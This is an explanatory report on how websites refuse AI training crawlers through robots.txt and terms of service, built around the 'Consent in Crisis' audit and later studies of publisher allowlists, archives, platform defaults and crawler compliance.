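# Websites' refusals of AI crawlers and the "Consent in Crisis" study

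## What robots.txt does and what the 2024 study found

Robots.txt is a plain text file in which a website's operator lists what automated programs may fetch from the site. The convention dates from 1994 and for most of its history mattered mainly to search engines. Since mid-2023, many operators have used it to turn away companies that collect web pages to train AI models. In July 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective of researchers who work on data transparency, published *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), which it believed to be the first large audit of these refusals over time. The audit covers about 14,000 web domains. Its central finding is that refusals multiplied within a year and are far more common on the sites that supply the most text.

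### Crawlers, archives and corpora

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and saves them, usually finding new pages by following links. Search engines run crawlers to build their indexes, and AI developers run them to gather training text. OpenAI's training crawler is called GPTBot, and Anthropic's is called ClaudeBot. Developers can also take pages from Common Crawl, a free, non-profit archive of the web whose crawler is called CCBot. Common Crawl (2025) says that it adds several billion new pages a month and that more than 10,000 research papers cite its data. Developers have used the archive heavily to train language models. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times said Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

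A raw crawl is full of duplicates and junk, so developers filter it into a cleaner collection called a corpus. C4, one of the most widely used public corpora, comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl and holds text from 15.9 million web domains (site addresses such as example.com). Researchers measure corpora in tokens, the units into which software splits text for a model, each roughly a short word or part of one. Counting tokens instead of sites gives a newspaper with decades of articles more weight than a plumber's three-page site.

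### How a site refuses a crawler

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more lines naming crawlers, and the lines under them allow or disallow parts of the site. Three lines are enough to bar OpenAI's training crawler and admit Google's search crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: Googlebot
```

The slash in the second line stands for every page on the site. The third line opens a group for Googlebot and puts no rules in it. Under the current standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022), an empty group at the end of a file allows everything. Googlebot would be allowed in even without that line, because a crawler that finds no group with its own name follows the group for all crawlers, marked with an asterisk, and if the file has no such group, no rules apply. ClaudeBot is therefore also allowed to crawl the whole site. An operator who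 wants to keep out AI crawlers but not search engines has to know and list the name of each AI crawler. This explains much of what Longpre and colleagues found in 2024.

A crawler's operator decides whether to read robots.txt and comply, because the file cannot block access. Koster writes that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a site that needs to control access should use something like a password. All the major search engines comply, and Longpre and colleagues point to practical reasons for doing so. The rules keep crawlers from overloading servers and steer them away from traps, such as calendar pages that link to one another endlessly. Complying also gives sites less reason to devise countermeasures.

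The effect of a refusal beyond crawling depends on the company. When a site blocks GPTBot in robots.txt, OpenAI takes this as a sign that it should not train its foundation models on the site's content. The block does not apply to OpenAI's search crawler, which has a separate name and setting. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" when ChatGPT fetches a page to answer a user's question.

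A refusal also applies only to future crawling. Anthropic says that a site that blocks ClaudeBot signals that its "future materials" should stay out of the training data. Common Crawl does not alter its published archive files. Skrenta (2025), the organisation's executive director, explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that staff respond to removal requests by filtering the pages out of later crawls and hiding them in the public search tools. In June 2026, according to Tobitt, a trade body for US digital publishers sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter that called for, among other things, the removal of its members' content from existing datasets. Site owners have even less control over C4, a filtered copy of a 2019 crawl that has been downloaded at least 100,000 times, and changes to robots.txt files in 2024 removed nothing from it.

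The percentages of C4 "restricted" in 2024 are the share of its tokens that came from domains that had since posted a refusal. That text is still in the corpus. The percentages approximate how much a developer would lose by collecting the same corpus again and obeying the robots.txt files.

### How the study worked

Longpre and colleagues started from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public corpora built on Common Crawl. RefinedWeb contains pages from 2008 to February 2023, drawn from 33 million domains. Dolma contains pages from May 2020 to June 2023, drawn from 45 million domains. About 10.1 million domains appear in all three.

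The head sample consists of the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens to each corpus, or 3,950 domains after duplicates are removed. To represent the ordinary web, the team also drew 10,000 domains at random from the 10.1 million common to the corpora. A domain had to pass three sets of quality filters to be in that pool, so the researchers acknowledge that the random sample may lean towards better-known or better-made sites.

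The team used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, to collect monthly copies of each domain's home page, robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. The Wayback Machine does not hold every site for every month, so the team left out domains it could not retrieve and computed each month's shares over the domains that existed at the time. The gaps still make the terms-of-service series jagged in places, and they probably inflate the number of sites that seem to have had no terms page.

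Paid annotators then reviewed the whole head sample and 2,000 of the random domains. They recorded each site's purpose, whether it had advertising or a paywall, whether its content came mainly from users, and where its legal terms were. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify each terms document by whether it forbade crawling, AI use, both or neither. On 100 sites that the researchers had checked by hand, the model's classifications for crawling and AI were correct about 89% of the time. The study did not measure how much of these sites' content was AI-generated.

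"Consent in Crisis" graded each domain's robots.txt on a seven-step scale, from no file to a complete bar, for the crawlers of five AI developers (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta) and two archives (Common Crawl and the Internet Archive). In all its robots.txt figures, a domain counts as restricted if it completely bars at least one of these organisations. This definition can overstate or understate how restrictive a site is. A newspaper that bars only GPTBot counts the same as one that bars all seven organisations, and a site that closes only its article archive does not count.

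### How far the refusals had spread by April 2024

On that definition restrictions rose steeply within a year, whichever body of text one takes as the denominator.

| Tokens from restricted domains, as a share of | About a year earlier | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| all tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma | about 1% | 5–7% |
| head-sample tokens, across the three corpora | under 3% | 20–33% |
| news tokens in the head sample | 3% | nearly 45% |

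Longpre and colleagues found that robots.txt fully restricted 28% or more of the text from C4's top 2,000 domains. Restrictions began to rise directly after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that sites can put in robots.txt to refuse Google's AI products without leaving its search engine. Most of the sites that moved to a complete ban already had moderate restrictions, such as a few disallowed directories, while fewer had none.

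Press accounts and the study's own abstract set the figures of 5% and 28% for C4 side by side, and they can look like rival estimates. They fit together because the head is a small part of the corpus. The researchers' estimate for a whole corpus combines what they observed in the head with what the random sample suggests about everything else, and in the random sample only 3.4% of domains were restricted. Suppose that the head supplies 7% of C4's tokens and that the 3.4% holds for the tokens in the remaining 93%:

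0.07 × 28% + 0.93 × 3.4% ≈ 2.0% + 3.2% ≈ 5%

The 7% head share is an assumption, chosen because it reproduces the published total. That total has a margin of 1.5 percentage points either way, so any head share from under 1% to about 13% would be compatible with it. Even 7% would be a lot of text from 2,000 domains, which are about one in 8,000 of the domains in C4. They account for roughly two fifths of the restricted tokens in this calculation.

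The top domains also differ in kind from the rest. News sites and periodicals make up half of the top 2,000 domains and about 5% of the random sample. A quarter of the top domains have paywalls, compared with fewer than 2% of the random ones, and 53% carry advertising, compared with 5%. Among the 100 largest domains, the restricted share reaches 38%. Sites that earn money from readers plausibly have the most reason to refuse crawlers, though the study shows only a correlation. If crawlers respect robots.txt, a new corpus would contain less from news sites, forums and social media, and relatively more from company sites and shops.

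The team also roughly tested whether AI products compete with those news sites. It compared the C4 head with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, by having GPT-4o label 1,000 of the conversations. News sites hold nearly 40% of the head's tokens, yet fewer than 1% of the queries seemed to concern news, while over 30% were requests for creative writing. The comparison is weak because the conversations came through a service on a technical website whose visitors may not be typical, GPT-4o mislabelled 18% of the 50 that the team checked, and a model may use what it learned from news to answer questions on other subjects. The researchers warn against treating the result as a stronger case for fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

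### Which companies the sites refuse

The 28% figure for the head of C4 is the share closed to at least one organisation. The share closed to any single organisation is lower and varies widely.

| Organisation | Share of C4 head tokens barred to it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI products) | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
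| Google Search | 1.0% |

Nearly all of the 28% thus consists of sites that refuse OpenAI, perhaps among others. Common Crawl's row is more relevant to a corpus like C4, whose makers used Common Crawl's data instead of crawling the web themselves. A successor built the same way in 2024 would have lost the 13.3% of head tokens closed to CCBot, about half the headline figure. Anthropic and Common Crawl probably have the same percentage because Anthropic's policy at the time was to respect bans on CCBot as well as on its own crawler.

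The 1.0% figure for Google Search shows that operators were refusing AI, not crawling in general. They are unlikely to have objected six times as strongly to OpenAI as to Meta. "Consent in Crisis" suggests that many administrators did not know the names of the smaller or less visible crawlers, or could not keep their files up to date. Such omissions favour companies with little-known crawlers. Sites that barred at least one other organisation in the comparison also barred OpenAI in 91.5% of cases and Meta in 52.2%.

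Some operators listed the wrong crawler name. The study found that 4.5% of websites barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot. Anthropic told the researchers that the first two names were not its own, and nobody seems to know where they came from. Anthropic's current documentation lists ClaudeBot and two other crawlers, but neither of those names. Under the matching rules, a group for "anthropic-ai" does not apply to ClaudeBot. ClaudeBot follows the group for all crawlers if the file has one, and otherwise treats the site as unrestricted.

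Because of such errors, Longpre and colleagues argued for a protocol in which a site states how others may use its pages, instead of listing who may fetch them. Engineers, publishers and AI companies had the same complaint at a 2024 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design. According to *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026), publishers had to consult each AI vendor to learn how to opt out, then keep watching for new vendors and changed policies.

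On 30 October 2026, Kelley proposed a partial remedy in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It was a robots.txt group named `__usage_ai-training`, which identifies a purpose instead of a crawler. A site could disallow everything under that heading and then allow specific material, such as its press kit. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, where Kelley works, all backed the idea (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Sites will have to add the new group themselves, because the existing group for all crawlers never matches it (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). The proposal is one engineer's draft, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body that received it, has not endorsed it. Anthropic began to recognise the signal the day it was proposed, though a rule that names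 ClaudeBot still takes priority over it. OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to implement it "in the coming months".

### What the terms of service add

Websites also refuse crawlers in their terms of service, and far more of the web is closed this way than through robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 45% of all tokens in C4 come from domains whose terms restrict crawling or AI use, as do a little over half of those in RefinedWeb and Dolma. These estimates are much less precise than the robots.txt estimates. The detailed calculation for C4 gives 43%, plus or minus 15 percentage points.

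Restrictions in websites' terms of service grew by a relative 26–53% in the year to April 2024. Even the highest of those rates implies that they already covered more than a quarter of C4 in April 2023. Most of these clauses forbid automated copying in general, and clauses that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. Crawlers mostly cannot read the terms, so they matter mainly because a site might later rely on them in court.

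A site's terms and its robots.txt file often disagree. Terms can make distinctions that robots.txt cannot express, such as allowing research but forbidding commercial use. A site that tries to enforce such terms by barring all crawlers in robots.txt also shuts out academic ones, a side effect the researchers warned of. They also report that 35.1% of the C4 head has terms against crawling but no robots.txt file, and that 20.3% has a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms. Both figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that the share of head domains lacking either document had fallen almost to zero. The 35.1% may include sites whose robots.txt files exist but restrict nothing. The exact extent of the disagreement is therefore uncertain.

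Neither document necessarily expresses the wishes of the people who made the content. "Consent in Crisis" aims to measure the intentions of website administrators, who often don't hold the copyright. A forum's owner decides what its robots.txt file contains, and the members who wrote the posts may want something else. Nottingham and Krishnan record the same objection from the workshop, and also the objection that a site's refusal does not carry over when someone copies its text to another site. The study does not treat the absence of a refusal as consent either, since an operator who had never heard of GPTBot in 2022 could hardly have decided to admit it.

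### The forecast

Longpre and colleagues forecast the next year of their series using SARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its recent values, its recent forecasting errors and any pattern that repeats at regular intervals. They expected robots.txt to restrict another 2–4% of all tokens in the three corpora by April 2025, on top of the 5–7% already restricted. For the head sample, they forecast an increase of 7–11 percentage points. They expected terms of service to restrict another 6–10% of all tokens.

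A projection of this kind does not account for why sites refuse AI crawlers. Robots.txt restrictions were rare until mid-2023, then jumped when two large companies published names that site operators could list in the file, so the forecast rests on less than a year of rapid change. Growth could slow once the willing sites had acted, if the jump was a one-time reaction to those announcements, or continue for years if administrators were still learning the names of other crawlers.

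## What publishers, researchers and AI developers want

### Publishers: lost visits, crawling costs and licences

Some large publishers have stopped listing the crawlers they refuse and now list only those they admit. Dow Jones made this change in May 2026 to the robots.txt files of its consumer news sites, including The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reported the change in November. The Journal's list of admitted bots has more than 60 entries, including search crawlers and three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. Nolly Evans, the chief development officer of Dow Jones, said that the new default "signals to third parties that they must negotiate and partner directly with us".

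Reuters and Time also decided on allowlists that May, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Time admits about 70 bots. Reuters admits bots that are licensed, send readers, keep the site running or support its advertising. The practice is still rare. Deck cites a check by Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, in which about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites barred all bots by default. Many of those sites belong to News Corp.

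Publishers complain above all about lost visits. Search engines also copied their pages but sent readers back, whereas an AI answer can replace the visit. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at The Telegraph, said publishers block AI bots because "there's almost no value exchange", Press Gazette reported. The data in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* fit this complaint. Pew obtained the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025, which contained 68,879 different Google searches. It repeated each search in April to see whether Google put an AI-written summary above the results, and found one for about 18% of the searches.

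| What users did next | Search with an AI summary | Search without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a traditional result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Chowdhury (2026) points out in *terms.txt* that Pew does not claim the summaries caused the difference. Because the researchers repeated the searches weeks later, they could not be sure which users had seen a summary. The two groups of searches also differ in length, since only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types a newspaper's name wants to open its site, while someone who types a full question may want only a fact and might have clicked less even without a summary. If the summaries caused the whole gap, they would have cut clicks on traditional results by about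 8% across all searches (a 47% drop on the 18% of searches that produced a summary). The loss would grow as Google showed summaries for more searches.

Robots.txt gives publishers little power over this loss. Google uses the same crawler for search and for AI features, so a site that blocks the crawler also disappears from Google search, which supplies roughly 88% of referral traffic by Chowdhury's account. Britain's competition regulator has given publishers a right to refuse AI in search, but publishers told Digiday that they can barely use it.

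For other AI companies, the usual evidence is a ratio from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. The ratio is the number of pages a company's crawlers request for each visit the company sends back. In mid-2026, according to figures Chowdhury collected, it was about 5 for Google, 190 for Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic. Anthropic's ratio had been about 70,900 in one week of June 2025. These ratios probably overstate the imbalance, because visits from mobile apps often arrive without a label saying where they came from. Crawling for training also sends no visitors by design, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them. Even so, missing labels alone probably don't explain the wide gap between Google and the rest.

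Publishers also pay to serve pages to bots. In a Known Agents index of more than 5,000 randomly selected sites, bots accounted for about 34% of pageviews over 90 days, and about 29% of those bots were related to AI. Alphonse Hardel, who runs content licensing at Reuters, told Digiday that the savings from reduced bot traffic can almost cover the price of a bot-blocking service.

Publishers have more to gain from licensing. Hardel concedes that robots.txt is "non-binding" and treats it as an invitation to talk. Reuters has licences with Microsoft and Meta, and Hardel said that obstructing scrapers had previously helped to bring companies into negotiations. The magazine publisher People Inc. goes further and blocks bots at its servers. When it switched to an allowlist, the number of bot names it turned away rose from roughly 2,100 to more than 30,000. Lindsay Van Kirk, a senior vice president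 there, argued that blocking slows even the bots that get through, and costs operators money if they must rent home internet connections to disguise their bots.

Besides refusing crawlers, publishers can sue AI developers or lobby Congress. Refusal is the cheapest option, and small sites can seldom afford the other two. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, says the company will ask AI developers to pay "or we'll sue you". Guaglione (2026) reported in *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’* that more than 300 publishing executives went to Washington in September 2026 to ask Congress to act against unauthorised scraping.

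The best argument against blocking, made by people in publishing, is that a site that refuses AI companies may lose the visitors they send. One executive told a Digiday event that referrals from chatbots had begun to rise and that the company's search team had asked for the blocking to stop. Reuters says that its allowlist has not reduced traffic, but it watched the bots visiting its site for two years before choosing which to refuse. Its experience may not apply to a publisher that blocks everything at once. People Inc. did that and briefly broke its own email syndication, because it had forgotten about the bots that check links.

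### Archives and researchers: damage to bystanders

Longpre and colleagues call academic and non-commercial users the "secondary victims" of a conflict mainly between content creators and commercial AI developers. They say these users are harmed when operators tire of listing AI crawlers one by one and bar every crawler with an asterisk. Other operators bar web archives so that AI companies cannot collect the same pages there. Among sites that barred at least one other organisation in the study's comparison, 83.4% barred Common Crawl and 32.3% barred the Internet Archive.

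The Internet Archive has since lost access to many more news sites. By April 2026, 241 sites denied its crawler access, including The New York Times and USA Today, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Wired. A month later, the Nieman Journalism Lab counted more than 340 local news sites that restricted it, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, called the Wayback Machine "an amazing resource" but said that whatever it stores will end up with both the big AI companies and smaller developers.

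The Internet Archive replies that blocking destroys a public record. It says journalists use the Wayback Machine to check claims or recover deleted pages for more than 100 news articles a month. It also cites a 2024 Pew study, which found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone a decade later, and its own staff's analysis, which found copies of roughly 15% of otherwise vanished pages in the Wayback Machine. Blocking would also hinder research like "Consent in Crisis", which used the Wayback Machine's copies to reconstruct eight years of robots.txt files.

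Publishers and the Internet Archive disagree about whether AI companies use the Wayback Machine to collect publishers' articles. Mark Graham, its director, calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (Graham, 2026), and says that the archive limits bulk downloads. Deck, who interviewed publishers about their decisions, found none that could point to direct evidence of such scraping. In The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, publishers respond that the archive's interface for software would have been an "obvious place" for AI companies to collect articles. Longpre and colleagues also state that data from both archives has been taken for AI training. The publishers' lack of evidence does little to show that scraping isn't happening, because a publisher cannot see who downloads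 its articles from somebody else's archive.

Common Crawl is a harder case, because AI developers are among its main users. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that twenty publishers, including CNN and NBC, had opted out of its archive by April 2026. Skrenta argues that linguists, translators and public health researchers depend on the archive, and that without a shared one, companies would hold the record of the web. AI companies have donated to Common Crawl, but Skrenta says the donations cover a small fraction of its needs and give them no influence. Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) reports that the organisation is helping to develop standards for content preferences and continues to refine an opt-out registry.

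Publishers still have a good reason to block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Anyone can download Common Crawl's files, so a site that admits CCBot for linguistics research cannot keep its text out of commercial training. The researchers' complaint is stronger against robots.txt, which offers no way to make that distinction, than against the publishers who have to use it.

Discussing the study in July 2024, the European think tank Open Future argued that if developers must buy access, those with the most money will have the most data, because small companies and research projects cannot afford licences. The Journal's allowlist, for example, includes OpenAI's bots, but a university laboratory would have to negotiate. Open Future expects less harm to researchers in Europe, where copyright law has a research exception that contracts cannot override, but it warns that blanket bans will still hurt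 web archives and search tools. Like Longpre and colleagues, it wants standard signals that distinguish one use from another, and neither group asks developers to ignore refusals.

### AI developers: reading is free unless the owner objects

Developers base their case on the principle that copyright protects an author's expression, not the facts themselves. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes "facts and knowledge belonging to everyone". Developers argue that training on articles is fair use and needs no licence, because a model learns patterns from public text and does not replace the articles. OpenAI nevertheless lets sites refuse its crawlers, and presents itself as a pioneer of such controls. It also says that the news industry's financial troubles began before ChatGPT.

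The US Department of Justice made a fuller version of the case in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in September 2026 in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. It argues that an article exists to inform or entertain readers, while a developer copies it to build a system that can write, translate and answer questions. In the department's view, this difference of purpose makes the copying "transformative", which counts heavily towards fair use. The department also uses the researchers' argument about money against the publishers. It says that if training required licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could pay, and most of the fees would go to old media companies with large back catalogues.

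This filing gives the view of one party with an interest in American AI, and courts do not have to adopt it. The department addresses only the copying done in training and says that collecting text and producing answers may raise separate legal questions. It therefore leaves open whether a company may fetch pages from a site whose robots.txt file disallows its crawler. In a footnote, the department observes that publishers can sell, and have sold, access to live and paywalled material whether or not training is fair use, which supports the publishers' strategy of controlling access to their sites.

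Others defend machine reading as a freedom. Skrenta told a journalist that "the robots are people too", according to PPC Land. TechSpot reported that OpenAI urged the US government in 2025 to protect a "freedom to learn" and warned that Chinese companies faced no similar limits. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, says that paywalls, terms of service and court orders would turn learning from a public good into a "fragmented privilege".

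The argument for access is more persuasive when an AI tool fetches a page at a user's request. Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* describes using an AI tool to check drafts for fairness against the articles they discuss, and finding that some publishers block it. The tool reads one page for one reader, much as a web browser does. Some publishers accept this distinction. Reuters allows the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, and Press Gazette reported an analysis of 50 large sites in which 24 allowed that bot and 32 allowed Perplexity's equivalent. A publisher can still object that the user reads the AI's answer and never sees the advertisements that paid for the article.

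Critics of the developers' position object to treating text as available unless its owner opts out. "Copyright law is not an opt-out regime", the trade body for US digital publishers wrote in its 2026 letter to Common Crawl, which Press Gazette quotes. On this view, a developer gains no rights when an owner says nothing, and owners should not have to find the correct signal to keep their own rights. Nottingham and Krishnan note that pages written before their authors had heard of language models carry no refusal, so an opt-out system treats them as available. A developer also cannot apply a condition such as "non-commercial only" to part of a general-purpose model, because the model draws on everything it learned whenever it answers. The developer must leave the text out or train a separate model for each set of conditions.

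The shared training opt-out of October 2026 makes it easier to object but leaves the burden of objecting with the owner.

### The facts in dispute

The Internet Architecture Board's workshop in Washington in September 2024 brought together people from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, News Corp, the BBC, the Financial Times and Common Crawl, along with Shayne Longpre. Nottingham and Krishnan's account, published in May 2026, quotes one participant as saying "robots.txt is broken and we broke it", though it names no speakers. It does not claim to record a consensus, but it shows that both those who feared a shortage of data and those who wanted to refuse AI training thought the existing system served them badly.

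Participants disagreed about how much the refusals matter. Some worried that AI developers were losing data, but at least one AI vendor said that "there are plenty of tokens available" even if many sites opt out. Publishers saw a threat to their relationships with customers, and perhaps to whole industries. Others feared that defensive blocking would close the web to search and other uses that had little to do with AI. Participants most often blamed the lack of trust on the fact that nobody can check whether AI companies respect a refusal. But they broadly agreed to leave enforcement and auditing out of the first round of standards work, so a better signal alone would not remove that cause of distrust.

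This dispute is partly about rights, which measurement can't settle, but each position also depends on facts that can be measured. The developers' rule works only if the signals express what website owners want. Even an explicit ban is weak evidence of the owner's wishes if a hosting company set it.

Publishers care most about whether crawlers obey their refusals, because a company that can ignore a refusal without consequence has little reason to negotiate. But Reuters also values its public allowlist as a benchmark for spotting unauthorised scraping and for discussions about enforcement.

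The value of a licence for training depends on how much worse a model becomes without the refused text. If the vendor at the workshop was right, publishers have little to sell for training, small developers lose little by obeying the refusals, and the Justice Department has less reason to fear licence fees. The gaps in the Wayback Machine would remain, because its users need the missing pages themselves.

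## Who sets the refusals and whether crawlers obey them

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected the robots.txt files of the million sites that Chrome users visit most. They found that 10.6% of these sites completely barred GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Of the million sites, 9.5% completely barred Common Crawl's CCBot and 4.0% completely barred Google's search crawler. These figures cannot extend the 2024 study's series because they count sites and that study counted tokens, but they show the same pattern of larger sites refusing more often.

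In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tracked about 51,600 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024 and found that refusals surged in 2023, then rose slowly. A few sites dropped their bans, probably after signing licences. The surge seems to have been at least partly a one-time reaction to the announcement of GPTBot.

News outlets refuse AI crawlers more than most sites do, but refusal varies widely among outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 outlets to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources.

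| Outlets rated | Share barring GPTBot |
|---|---|
| politically neutral | 58.0% |
| left-leaning | 19.6% |
| right-leaning | 4.1% |
| high in factual reporting | 55.4% |
| mixed | 8.4% |
| low | 3.7% |

A developer that obeys robots.txt can therefore collect partisan and unreliable outlets more easily than careful ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this effect in FineWeb, a public corpus filtered from Common Crawl. Outlets rated high in factual reporting supplied 0.46% of its tokens in the 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 release. Refusals may explain only part of that fall, because the comparison starts three years before GPTBot existed.

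### Platform defaults

Opt-outs are rare on the ordinary web, and in some countries a software company set most of the ones researchers can find. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled the domains that Common Crawl had recorded under the national endings of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. In October 2026, 3,445,751 of these sites responded. The share that published an opt-out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The opt-out was usually either a robots.txt group barring a named AI crawler from the whole site or the line `Content-Signal: ai-train=no`, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025 so that sites could refuse a particular use of their content instead of a particular crawler. Lawenda did not count files that bar every crawler, since they don't mention AI.

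Lawenda then compared each file with the templates of website platforms and hosting companies. If a file matched a template that includes the opt-out by default, Lawenda attributed the opt-out to the platform or hosting company. By this measure, defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15–20% in the other three countries.

The difference comes almost entirely from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Its help pages describe separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training. By default, the platform permits search, leaves AI answers open and refuses training. Lawenda opened a trial shop and found these defaults already selected. Archived copies of 25 shops' files show that the training refusal appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests a single software release. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech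 opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, assuming that none of those shops would have refused on their own.

Opt-outs that owners must switch on are much rarer:

| Vendor's setting | If the owner does nothing | Share of the vendor's sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shops | training refused | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops | training refused | 60–67% |
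| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | no opt-out | 0.3–2.1% |
| Squarespace's AI setting | no opt-out | 0.2% |

The vendors have different customers, so the table does not isolate the effect of the default. Shops refuse far more than Squarespace sites do, even though a shop selling garden furniture may care less about AI training than a photographer does.

Many people who would like to refuse AI crawlers never do. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. About 75% wanted to bar AI crawlers once they understood the option, but in a separate sample of artists' Squarespace sites, only 17% had switched on the one-click setting for doing so. Four of the eight hosting services most popular with artists gave them no way to change robots.txt. One of those four, Carbonmade, barred GPTBot and CCBot on every customer's site, and the other three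 barred no AI crawlers.

Default settings are less of a problem for the 2024 study's figures on the largest domains. Lawenda found that sites on a standard popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unlisted ones, and few Shoptet shops are on that list. A newspaper that bars GPTBot has probably decided to do so. Whether a small site refuses AI crawlers is much weaker evidence of what its owner wants.

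### Opt-outs that Common Crawl cannot see

Lawenda's country lists, like any audit sample drawn from recent Common Crawl data, miss many of the sites that refuse crawlers. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that bars its crawler, CCBot, rarely enters the archive.

Slovakia's domain registry publishes a complete list of its domains, so Lawenda could measure the gap. In a random sample from the registry, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out. The rate was 2.94% among sites that Common Crawl had recorded and 4.78% among the rest. Most of the difference came from sites that barred CCBot, which made up 2.75% of the unrecorded sites and 0.35% of the recorded ones. The difference in opt-outs that did not name CCBot was small enough to be due to chance. The Common Crawl list thus understated the Slovak rate by 1.36 percentage points, or about a third.

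The Slovak list also overstated the role of vendors. Defaults account for 71% of the opt-outs on that list but only 30% of those in the registry sample. Files written for a single site account for another 47% of the registry sample's opt-outs. Software produced some of these files too, since a check of single-site files on the country lists classed 43% as generated.

"Consent in Crisis" largely avoided this problem because its three corpora consist of pages collected by June 2023, before most sites had reason to bar CCBot. The researchers could then look up what those domains did later. A team repeating the audit with a 2026 corpus would start from a list that already excluded many sites that refuse crawlers, and might conclude that refusals had declined. The survey of the top million sites also avoids the problem in its 2025 figures, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took their list from Chrome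 and fetched the files themselves.

### Whether a default counts as consent

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent" and considers its legal status open. The argument against counting it is that an opt-out is meant to record the rights holder's decision. Many shopkeepers have presumably never opened the settings page, and some publish photographs or descriptions that belong to their suppliers. Earlier signals, such as the Do Not Track browser setting, mattered only as far as the companies receiving them accepted them as the user's choice. AI developers could likewise object that a line Shoptet wrote does not express the shopkeeper's choice.

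Shoptet does, however, document the setting and let shop owners change it, and about 1% of its shops carry a line that permits every use. People also routinely let others manage their rights. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court attributed an image agency's reservation of rights to the photographer whose picture the agency had licensed. A shop platform has a weaker claim to reserve rights on its customers' behalf, because they hire it to run a shop, not to manage copyright.

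The objection that defaults don't show what site owners want also applies when a platform sets no refusal, because its customers' sites then stay open to AI crawlers without the owners having decided anything. A developer would be inconsistent if it dismissed Shoptet's refusals as mere defaults but treated an unchanged Squarespace robots.txt file as permission. Asking owners at sign-up gives better evidence of their wishes than either default, and Cloudflare has done this for new domains since July 2025.

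### Which crawlers obey

The training crawlers of the best-known companies have mostly obeyed robots.txt in tests. Liu and colleagues set up two small websites and recorded every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt barred all crawlers, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited on their own. Seven complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and one of Meta's crawlers. Bytespider, owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, read the file but took the pages anyway. The ninth, ChatGPT-User, visited once without reading the file.

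Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite this study and a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues as evidence that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respect the file. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how online shops handle AI agents, Kim and colleagues also found that crawlers in general obeyed strict rules less often than lenient ones. This is a problem for publishers, who usually ban AI companies completely.

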